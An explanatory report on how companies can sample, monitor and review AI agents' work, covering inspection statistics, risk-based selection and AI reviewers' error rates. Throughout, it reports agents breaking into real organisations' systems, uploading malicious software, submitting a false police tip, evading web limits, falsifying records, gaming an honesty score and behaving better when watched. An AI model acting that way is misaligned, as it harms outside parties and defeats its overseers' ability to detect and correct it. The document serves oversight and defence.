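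If people check every item in the rejected batches and repair the faults they find, the final output can have a lower share of faults than the agents' original work. The standards organisation ASTM calls this final share of faults the average outgoing quality. With samples of 59 and large batches, agents with a 1% error rate leave faults in 0.55% of the final output. Agents with a 5% error rate leave faults in only 0.24%, because the company rejects 95% of their batches and people check nearly everything. The customer receives good work in both cases, so a company that measured only the quality of its final output could overlook how much of that quality came from its reviewers.

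### Checking a continuous stream

Agents that answer customers or merge changes all day do not produce natural batches. Harold Dodge devised an inspection plan for continuous output like this in 1943, originally for factory production lines. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes how it works. The inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are good, then checks only a randomly chosen fraction until one of those is faulty, and then goes back to checking every item.

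If i is the required run of good items, f is the fraction and p is the error rate, the share of items that people review in the long run is:

share reviewed = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives this formula along with many later variations on the plan. With a run of 50 and a fraction of one tenth, and if reviewers repair every fault they find, the results are:

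| Agents' error rate | Share of items reviewed | Faults left in the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 59% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

The plan adjusts the amount of reviewing to the quality of the work without anyone having to estimate the error rate. On average, at most about 2.2% of the output remains faulty, however bad the agents are, as long as their error rate is steady.

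The number of reviews still grows in proportion to output. At a 1% error rate, the plan takes about 155 reviews a day for 1,000 items and about 15,500 for 100,000. The larger figure is far more than the 299 reviews a company would need to rule out a 1% error rate, because the plan also repairs some of the faults. A company can lower the fraction it reviews as output grows, and some of the plans that Hryniewicz describes do this in steps after long runs of good work. Others return to full checking only if a second fault soon follows the first, which avoids constant switching between full and partial checking.

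When reviewers check a smaller fraction of items, they take longer to notice that agents have gotten worse. An average of nine faulty items pass before reviewers catch one if they check a tenth of the items, and 99 pass if they check a hundredth. These averages are the same whether the error rate jumps to 5% or 50%, but the total number of items produced before a fault is caught differs. When reviewers check a tenth of the items, it takes about 200 items to catch a fault at a 5% error rate and about 20 at 50%.

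Those averages hold only if someone checks each chosen item immediately. Factory inspectors stood beside the line, but an agent's work may wait hours for a reviewer. If agents finish 1,000 items an hour, their error rate jumps to 5%, and chosen items wait two hours, about 90 more faulty items will go out unreviewed during the wait. A company can prevent this by holding each group of items until reviewers have cleared the sample from it. It can also return to full checking whenever it changes the model or the instructions, because the error rate is most likely to jump then.

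Agents may have to slow down during full checking. Reaching 50 good items in a row takes an average of 65 items at a 1% error rate, but about 1,900 at a 10% error rate. If reviewers can check only 200 items a day, the agents' work will pile up for nearly ten days at the higher rate.

Dodge assumed that the process was in statistical control, which Derman, Johns and Lieberman, in *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, define as every item having the same chance of a fault, independent of the other items. Clustered errors break this assumption. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still guarantees a limit on faults without it, but the limit is higher. Hryniewicz gives the limit as (1 − f)/(1 + i × f), which is 15% for a run of i = 50 and a fraction of f = 1/10, compared with 2.2% for a process in statistical control.

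The share of undetected faults would reach 15% only if the errors came at the worst possible times. Suppose that an agent does perfect work while reviewers check everything, and only faulty work while they check a tenth of the items. On average, nine faulty items pass before a reviewer catches the tenth, and the agent must then produce 50 good items before reviewers go back to checking a tenth. That makes nine undetected faults in every 60 items, or 15%. Hryniewicz says that statisticians attributed this pattern to an "evil demon" and often criticised it as unrealistic.

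Unlike a machine that stamps out metal parts, an AI agent might be able to respond to the inspector if it could read the review queue or see from the comments on its work that people were checking everything. The company should therefore keep that information from its agents and choose which items to review only after the agents have finished them.

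## How can review find rare or concealed actions?

A random sample measures common faults well, but it will usually miss actions that occur in only a handful of runs out of a hundred thousand. Some of these rare actions are serious, such as an agent breaking into another company's systems. To find them, reviewers have to choose where to look and allow for agents that behave differently when they expect a check.

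### Six runs in 141,006

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests. These were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs involved attacks on the same company.

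Suppose Anthropic had read a random 1,000 of these runs instead. Each of the six would have had a 0.7% chance of selection, so the chance of including at least one would have been:

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 4%

Anthropic would have needed to sample about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total, for a 95% chance of including at least one of the six. Those six runs made up three separate incidents, and a sample of that size would have had only a 13% chance of including at least one run from each. Raising that chance to 95% would have meant reading about 97% of all the runs.

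A fourth incident, from January, came to light in August and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic says its July search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have internet access. Staff noticed the transcripts while assembling files for METR, which was preparing an independent investigation. This seventh run therefore appears to lie outside the 141,006 on the original list, so reading every one of them would not have found it. The calculation for the other six runs still holds.

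Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others as severe. Finding all four is a useful but weak test of the scan, because Anthropic already knew what they looked like, and a scan that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20.

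### Choosing runs by their warning signs

Both of Anthropic's searches were forms of risk-based selection. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, suggest several signs for choosing which transcripts to read. Many of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. The first four signs in this table come from their guide, and the fifth reflects how much harm a mistake could do:

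| Sign | What may have happened | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Success in unusually few steps | The agent found a shortcut or a leaked answer | The task was easy |
| The run hit a limit on tokens or steps | The agent got stuck and tried to work around the obstacle | The task was long |
| Tool errors, such as "permission denied" | The agent tried something outside its permissions | A tool was broken |
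| Success on hard tasks but failure on easy ones | The agent had seen answers to the hard ones | Somebody misjudged the difficulty |
| Access to payments, personal data or official websites | The agent affected people outside the company | The task required it |

Signs like these would have made the July incidents stand out. The runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work. In one, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets on the internet, so simply counting outside addresses would probably have flagged the run.

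Risk-based selection finds the problems that somebody thought to look for, in the form they expected. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals by searching for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few cases, but when they read transcripts they discovered that models also refused in many other words.

The most useful signs are those the agent cannot influence. An agent may falsify its record, as some did in the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic has also described cases in which agents hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript. Even an agent that hides nothing can mislead a reviewer. In one July incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic later tested a new monitor on that transcript, the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. A network log would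 have shown the connection to a real website regardless of what the model wrote.

Risk also varies greatly between kinds of work. In AISI tests, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet across 122 runs, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*. If each action occurred in a different run, a random sample of 17 runs would have had a 95% chance of including at least one. But if a company mixed those 122 runs with Anthropic's 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about one of the 122. It makes more sense to separate risky work first and sample it much more heavily.

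### Adding a random part

To estimate how many faults the flags miss, reviewers also need a random sample of the other runs, and they have to weight the two groups correctly. In this invented example, agents complete 100,000 runs in a month and reviewers have time for 1,000:

| | Flagged runs | Other runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |
| Reviewed, chosen at random within the group | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
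| Faulty runs found | 80 | 3 | 83 |
| Error rate among reviewed runs | 20% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Runs that each reviewed run represents | 5 | 163 | |
| Estimated faulty runs | 400 | 490 | 890 |

The raw figure of 8.3% is far too high because reviewers read one flagged run in five but only one in 163 of the others. To correct it, they multiply each group's error rate by that group's share of all runs:

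overall error rate = 0.02 × 20% + 0.98 × 0.5% = 0.89%

The estimate also shows that the flags catch only about 400 of 890 faulty runs, or 45%, which a manager could not learn from the flagged runs alone.

A simple random sample of 1,000 runs would estimate the overall error rate about as precisely as the company's sample, but would contain only about nine faulty runs instead of 83. Most of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, since three faults in 600 runs are compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 1.5%. The real total could plausibly be between 500 and 1,800 faulty runs.

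The weights are valid only if reviewers choose at random within each group. If they pick the 400 most alarming flagged runs, they can't apply the 20% to the other 1,600. They can still read the 50 most alarming runs if they treat these as a third group, read all of them, and give each a weight of one. Reviewers also need this weighting when they deliberately over-represent a rare but important category, as Dubois and colleagues recommend for conversations about mental health crises if these make up only 5% of the total.

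A random sample of this size will still almost certainly miss very rare actions that leave no warning sign. If one of the 98,000 unflagged runs had contained a concealed theft, the reviewers would have had a 0.6% chance of opening that run.

### The inspection game

When the staff are human, review can also prevent violations, because people who expect to get caught may not attempt them. Game theorists study this as the inspection game. The mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed an early version, about inspections under arms control agreements, at the RAND Corporation in 1962.

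Suppose a violation is worth g if nobody detects it, a detected violator loses L, and the chance of detection is q. The expected value of the violation is:

(1 − q) × g − q × L

This falls to zero when q reaches g / (g + L), and above that point a violator should expect to lose more than they gain. An employee who could gain $500 from a false expense claim, but would lose a job worth $49,500 if caught, has no financial reason to cheat once the chance of detection reaches 1%. If the only penalty were a $500 fine on top of repaying the money, the chance would have to reach 50%. Because q includes the reviewer's sensitivity, a company that reviews 2% of claims and recognises half of the false ones it reviews has a q of 1%.

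All this assumes that violators can't predict which cases the reviewers will check. If an inspector can visit a factory on only one day, Monday or Tuesday, and always chooses Monday, the owner can commit a violation on Tuesday without risk of being caught.

Choosing the day at random is better, but the two days should not be equally likely. Suppose the owner gains one point for an undetected violation, loses one for a detected violation, and gets zero for doing nothing. After a Monday visit, the owner knows that Tuesday is safe, so the inspector should visit on Monday only a third of the time. The owner can then expect a third of a point either from cheating on Monday or from waiting and cheating on Tuesday only if the inspector has already come. If the inspector tossed a coin instead, an owner who waited could expect half a point. Similarly, a review team that has spent its monthly budget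 by the 20th should keep that secret.

Keeping the overall inspection rate secret is less useful than keeping the selection of items secret. If deterrence works, inspectors find nothing for months, and a manager may stop the checks to save money, which makes violations worthwhile again. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that an inspector can do better by announcing a rate in advance and sticking to it. A company can do the same by publishing the share of work it reviews but not how it picks individual items.

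### Does an agent have anything to lose?

The formula is of little use for AI agents without a value for L. An agent has no salary or career to lose, and unless it keeps notes, its next run starts with no memory of the last. If L is zero, the threshold is g / g, or 100%, so a violation would be worthwhile even with a 99% chance of detection.

Review findings can affect an agent if the company uses them to change the agent's training, permissions or where it works. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding needless disclaimers to raise a score meant to reward honesty. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company discarded three days of training, went back to an earlier version and changed the tasks. This was more like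 a repair than a punishment, since it worked without the model having feared anything.

The formula applies more directly during reinforcement learning, because q affects what the model learns whether or not the model thinks about getting caught. Suppose that undetected cheating scores one point more than honest work and detected cheating scores one point less. Training will then tend to make cheating more common if graders detect less than half of it, and less common if they detect more than half.

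But a model can also learn to evade a fixed monitor. Training that penalises only what the monitor flags favours cheating that the monitor misses. Applying the monitor to random runs does not solve this, because it misses the same kinds of cheating in every run. Anthropic modified its monitor before using it in training to avoid encouraging evasion. A company should also keep at least one check out of training, so that it has an independent measure of what the model has learned.

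Review is also difficult because agents may recognise a check, and some models behave better when they do. Upstox relays Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected scrutiny, which Anthropic called a "moderate effect". When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 about its attack, the model admitted possible harm more readily if told that no outside observer would see the answers.

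Suspecting a test does not always make a model more careful, though. Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated and attacked anyway. When Anthropic reran parts of the transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. An agent that recognises a test could therefore behave either better or worse than it ordinarily does.

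Choosing runs for review only after they end avoids part of this problem. For deliberate tests, Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, propose cutting a real coding session partway through and having another AI continue it. This AI plays both the user and the tools, and steers the agent towards a temptation. In one scenario, the agent's own login fails while a colleague's valid login details are in a nearby file.

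To see whether the results looked real, Lim and Neo had an AI judge compare them with genuine sessions. The judge picked the continued sessions as more realistic 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the real sessions they started from and 29% for scenarios built from scratch. The agent expressed doubt about whether the situation was real in five of 900 tests, and it never said outright that it was a test. Some agents may have suspected a test without writing it down.

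These tests let reviewers study rare actions without waiting for them to happen, but they don't measure how often agents take such actions at work. The share of agents that misbehaved ranged from 1% to 94%, mostly depending on the scenario. If an agent misuses the colleague's login in 5% of tests, and one real session in 1,000 offers the opportunity, misuse should occur in about one real session in 20,000.

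### Detecting and correcting

Review is worth doing even if it deters nothing, because the company can correct what it finds. Agents that share a model and a setup tend to share faults, so one discovery can lead to a correction for all of them. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner and involved the same kind of mistake in the internet settings. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts, before it had identified every incident.

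Finding a recurring fault also takes much less review than deterring one. Even if reviewers detect only 5% of occurrences, they have a 95% chance of finding the fault within 59 occurrences, by the same arithmetic as for a sample of 59 items. That detection rate is reasonable for an agent that files documents in the wrong folder but terrible for one that deletes customers' data, because many customers would probably lose their data before reviewers found the fault.

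When even one occurrence would be too many, a safeguard has to stop the action before it takes effect. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts after the runs ended. In August, it added a monitor that looks for attempts to escape the test environment, blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Every false alarm interrupts legitimate work, so companies will probably want to reserve blocking for actions they can't undo.

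Detecting a problem also doesn't help if the person who receives the alert dismisses it. Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training tasks, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer. A company can check for this by having a second reviewer examine a random sample of dismissed flags.

### Time to detection

A useful measure of a review system is time to detection, the time between an action and when someone responsible for the agent recognises it. Two companies might both eventually find every violation, but one that takes a day will suffer much less damage than one that takes six months.

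Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes less severe cases than the July break-ins. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and reached data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits on which web pages it could open. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

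Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the forms it filled in belonged to the Philadelphia police, and it submitted a tip suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

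The delays in these cases varied widely:

| Action | When it happened | When somebody found or reported it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious software uploaded to a public registry | Before the July review | The registry's security system removed it | About an hour |
| The earliest of the July break-ins | April | Anthropic found it on 24 July | About three to four months |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January | Anthropic found it in August | Six to eight months |
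| False tip to the police | 18 July | Anthropic told the police on 7 October | 81 days |

Fifteen real systems had installed the malicious software within an hour, so even an hour's delay was too long. Anthropic may have detected the false tip in fewer than 81 days, because that figure includes any time between its discovery of the tip and its call to the police. Companies should separately record when an action happened, when it was detected, when it was corrected and when those affected were told, because a different team may be responsible for each delay.

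Anthropic began its review on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the 24th and notified the affected organisations on the 27th. Almost all of the delay came before the review began, even though the transcripts from April already contained the evidence. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either, so a company can't rely on victims to report them.

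How long an action is likely to continue before reviewers find it depends on how often it happens and how likely they are to detect each occurrence. If an agent does something forbidden ten times a day and reviewers detect 1% of occurrences, they will find the first one after ten days on average. If it happens once a month, the average wait is 100 months, or more than eight years. To find monthly events within a year, a company has to detect roughly one in twelve, which for most kinds of work requires good warning signs.

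The average detection delay for past incidents will make review look faster than it is, because incidents that nobody has found have no detection date. Suppose ten violations occur in January, reviewers find five in February and the other five remain hidden. The average delay for the known cases is about a month, although half the violations have already gone undetected for longer. The company can get a fairer figure by planting harmless violations in its records, without telling reviewers which they are, and counting how many they find by each date. It should keep the missed ones in the total.

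The measure's starting point also matters. In *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, The Next Web points out that legal duties to report incidents begin only once a company knows about them. A company that never reviewed its agents' work could therefore meet every reporting deadline. Counting from the action would show how long the people affected had gone without a warning.

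## Can AI systems do the reviewing?

Even a well-designed sample needs reviewers, and many companies are short of them. AI systems can read far more than people can, and companies increasingly use them to review agents' work. But AI reviewers make mistakes, and they may share the weaknesses of the agents they check, so people have to measure an AI reviewer's errors before relying on its verdicts.

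### The shortage of reviewers

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the average change merged by a Meta engineer had 105.9% more significant lines of code than a year earlier, and that the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. If both figures apply to the same changes, each developer now produces about three times as much code for others to review. The paper attributes more than 80% of the rise in changes to AI agents. Meta's engineers reviewed a falling share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands waiting. Chen and Stratton's estimates of review labour, from many other firms, also suggest that review work is increasing.

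*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by the publisher LeadDev of 377 engineers and managers, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits from that finding. Although 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code, 58% said they understood the intent of a change but not every detail. Nearly half (47%) said their organisations had agents review code that those same agents wrote.

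AI review has not obviously made it easier for developers to keep up with code reviews. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and 2,590 survey answers. Of those asked about keeping up with reviews, 56% said it had become harder and 22% said it had become easier. Of all respondents, 82% had used AI for review, but none of the study's four measures of AI use was associated with less difficulty keeping up. People who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because those with the longest queues were the most likely to try it.

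In the same survey, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. These answers are compatible with the first result, because someone who reviews each change faster can still fall behind if the number of changes grows more quickly. AI review also creates work. Among developers who answered questions about AI comments on others' changes, 89% had checked whether the comments were valid.

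### How much do AI reviewers miss?

In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a later check by the researchers marked 55 as wrong. Each model reviewed every change at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before answering.

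Opus 5.5 at high effort did best, accepting 45% of the wrong changes, and Haiku 5.5 at low effort did worst, accepting 78%. Over all nine settings, the models caught 41% of the wrong changes and rejected 9% of the correct ones. Shen and Zhang work on a product that relies on AI review, so they had little reason to make it look bad. But a reviewer would probably catch more faults in ordinary work, since the usual tests had already missed the faults in this study. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the written request may not have required what the stricter test checked.

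AI reviewers can also reject correct work. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test of twelve models on pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but the models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. With such a wide range, a published score is a poor guide to how a reviewer will perform on a company's own work.

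Cost is less of an obstacle. The Opus reviews cost under nine cents each on average, so a company could afford to have AI read every change even if people could read only a few hundred.

### Correcting the flag rate

The share of items that an AI reviewer flags differs from the share that are faulty, because the reviewer misses some faults and raises false alarms. If p is the true error rate, s is the sensitivity and f is the share of good items that the reviewer wrongly flags, then:

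flag rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives this in a slightly different notation and traces it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Suppose a reviewer has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and flags 8.75% of items. The true error rate is (8.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 5%. For 10,000 items, the numbers are:

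| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Good | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

Fewer than half of the flagged items are really faulty. Of the cleared items, 100 out of 9,125, or about 1.1%, are faulty.

To find an AI reviewer's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, people have to re-check random samples of both the items it flags and the items it clears. In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI reviewer flags, but those checks do not cover the cleared items.

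Suppose people re-check one in five flagged items, or 175, and find that 80 are faulty. They also re-check one in 25 cleared items, or 365, and find four faulty ones. Scaling these up gives 400 faulty flagged items and 100 faulty cleared ones, so the estimated sensitivity is 80%. But because the second figure is scaled up from only four items, the true number of faulty cleared items could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 250, which means a sensitivity between roughly 61% and 94%. To narrow the range, people would have to re-check more of the cleared items, even though nearly all of them are good.

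*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that having the AI judge more items makes the flag rate more precise but does not reduce the uncertainty from the human sample. In an example from *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a 95% interval narrower than ten percentage points requires about 200 human-checked answers, however many the AI has judged.

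### When the reviewer's error rates change

Once people have measured the reviewer's accuracy, a company can reuse the results in later months. If the flag rate rises to 12.5%, the formula gives an error rate of 10%, double the earlier rate. But a rise in the false-alarm rate from 5% to 9% would produce the same flag rate with no change in the agents' work. The company can tell which happened only by having people re-check some of the new items.

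This assumption is easy to overlook. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. An AI judge compared 65,704 pairs of points, and people had measured its sensitivity as 87% and its false-alarm rate as 3%. Their sample had no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the study had to assume that the judge did equally well on those. That assumption, which the study states openly, is plausible but untested. When the work being reviewed is an AI agent's, a new model may make fewer obvious mistakes and more subtle ones. The reviewer's sensitivity will then fall just as the work appears to improve.

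Small changes in an AI reviewer's instructions can affect its scores too. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) studied AI auditors that invent tests for other models. They gave some auditors records of how the model under test had behaved on a related benchmark. In one case, this raised the average score for cheating from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale. Giving the auditors only the benchmark's summary had much of the same effect. These auditors devise their own tests, so their scores probably vary more than those of a reviewer reading finished work. Still, a company should measure its reviewer again whenever it changes the reviewer's model, instructions or background material.

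*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unstable when the reviewer is weak, meaning that s and f are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. For the average Claude reviewer in the Django test, the difference was about 33 percentage points, so a one-point error in the flag rate would become a three-point error in the estimated error rate.

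### Combining many AI judgements with a few human ones

Prediction-powered inference is a way to use AI judgements without assuming that the reviewer's error rates stay constant. People check a new random sample each time, and the AI judges the same sample as well as a much larger set of items. The average difference between the human and AI judgements shows how far off the AI is:

estimate = AI average on the large set + average of (human − AI) on the human sample

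*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives an estimator that uses a sample checked by people to correct the AI's flag rate. Suppose the AI flags 8.75% of 10,000 items as faulty. People check another 500 items from the same month and find 25 faulty (5%), while the AI flags 44 (8.8%). The AI's rate on the sample is 3.8 percentage points too high, so the estimated fault rate for the 10,000 items is 8.75 − 3.8, or about 5%.

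The sample checked by people also gives 5% on its own, so the AI is worth adding only if it makes the estimate more precise. With the simple formula, the AI makes it less precise. An AI with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false alarm rate misjudges 5.75% of items, while only 5% of items are faulty, so the correction is noisier than the human count. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate typically falls from the truth, would be 1.1 percentage points with the AI and 0.98 without it.

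A refinement called PPI++ solves this by giving the AI's judgements a weight, λ:

estimate = human average + λ × (AI average on the large set − AI average on the human sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple formula, and setting it to 0 ignores the AI. The best λ in this example is about 0.42, which lowers the standard error to 0.81 points. Without the AI, people would have to check about 730 items to get the same standard error.

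That saving is useful, but modest for 10,000 extra judgements. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no method of this kind can more than halve the number of human checks needed if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased if the human-checked sample comes from a different mix of work than the items the AI judged. The older correction can handle a different mix as long as the reviewer's error rates stay the same. A company that can check a fresh random sample every month should therefore use prediction-powered inference. One that measures its reviewer's error rates only twice a year has to use the older correction and accept the risk that those rates have changed.

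### Shared blind spots

AI review works less well when the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. The most obvious case is a model that checks its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write code and rate how likely it was to be correct. When a model rated code in a fresh session, a working solution scored higher than a broken one 99% of the time, compared with 89% when it rated the code in the same reply that produced it. In another setting, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in a project's files.

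Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself. The bias appeared when the code was already part of the model's side of the conversation. Earlier research had found that models rate their own answers more highly, but *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model's answers may deserve the higher score. Khullar and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing ratings of the same work in different settings. The newest models they tested date from 2025, so the results may not hold for later ones, but starting a new session for review takes so little effort that there is little reason not to do it.

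A fresh session can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, so a second copy of the model would probably repeat a mistake like the misread invoice dates described earlier. To see how much this matters, suppose one reviewer misses a share m₁ of faulty items, another misses m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share that both miss:

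missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ × √(m₁(1 − m₁)) × √(m₂(1 − m₂))

For reviewers that miss 10% and 5% of faulty items, the result depends heavily on the correlation:

| Correlation between errors | Faulty items that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.5% |
| 0.26 | 2.2% |
| 0.36 | 2.9% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% |

The two middle correlations come from Gorbett and colleagues' experiments on 15 models with downloadable weights. The average correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family, such as two sizes of one developer's model, and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed. Under one method of reading the models' judgements, it was 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. Under another, it was 8.4% and 8.9%. Both methods read the judgements from activity inside the models instead of their written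 answers.

The accuracy of the two models probably mattered more than whether they came from the same family. Individual pairs jointly accepted from 0.5% to 29% of false claims. A company should therefore choose a reviewer mainly for its accuracy and treat a different family as a smaller benefit.

Two experiments with other kinds of work also found large overlaps. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses AI judges to check product labels for online shops, measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula for clustered samples, its 21 judges provided about as much information as 2.6 independent ones. Kohli tested nine judges from seven families on how pairs of sentences relate. The nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges, and the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. Even when all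 nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. Some of the pairs are ambiguous, so "wrong" there means differing from what most people said, but the result is still a reason not to treat a unanimous panel as proof.

Reviewers from different developers may be more helpful for finding specific faults. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and scripts). Two reviews by the model that wrote the originals found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the best outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. The experiment is also small, and Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews.

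Companies may not know whether their AI author and AI reviewer use different models. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) notes that public records rarely reveal which model a product uses, so two products from different sellers may run on the same model. Buyers can ask the sellers and put the answer in the contract.

Gorbett and colleagues also detect some shared errors without human labels. They ask two models to judge a claim and its opposite separately, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. A company could similarly ask its reviewers whether a change meets a requirement and, in another session, whether the change violates it. The method catches only contradictions, so it would miss an error if both reviewers accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

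### AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation

The investigation of the July attack relied on AI reviewers because people couldn't read the material themselves. Wijk and colleagues used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, often organised in large groups with some agents directing others, to search the transcripts for patterns and pick out passages for people to read. This took about $400,000 worth of model use and produced over a thousand pages of analysis.

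People tried to check the analysis but found the passages hard to interpret without much more context, so some mistakes went unnoticed for a while. One AI analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another reported invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were studying. For example, an attacking agent had used stolen login details to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive.

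GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered roughly 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were using a model to report on the misconduct of its own copies. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have recognised one. They did not have access to the internal model behind the other 95%, though a model from another developer might have been a better choice for at least some of the checks.

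Wijk and colleagues reply that without AI, the work would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. That is convincing, since even a large team could not have read so much text in six days. They also think that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. AI review was thus better than no review, but worse than human review would have been with enough time.

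The investigators' most reliable findings were those they could check against something other than the AI analysts' judgement. For example, they traced 100 random messages to the transcripts, where a matching action either existed or didn't. Descriptions of the agents' motives were much harder to confirm. Anyone who relies on AI analysts should expect a similar difference and have people spend more of their time on conclusions that require interpretation.

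### Should people still review every change?

Some organisations want no human review of code. Newman and colleagues quote the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They also cite guidelines from the Debian project and from OWASP, a software security foundation, that require human review of every change.

In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* (2026), Rachel Laycock, the technology chief of the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues for moving people's judgement to an earlier stage. She wants engineers to design systems together, work in pairs and turn important constraints into automated tests. They would still review unusual changes, such as those that affect security or a critical system. If an agent produces ten times as much code and a senior engineer has to inspect every line, the result is mostly a longer queue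 of code awaiting review. Laycock also doubts that an AI reviewer is the answer, because it speeds up the old process without anyone reconsidering its purpose.

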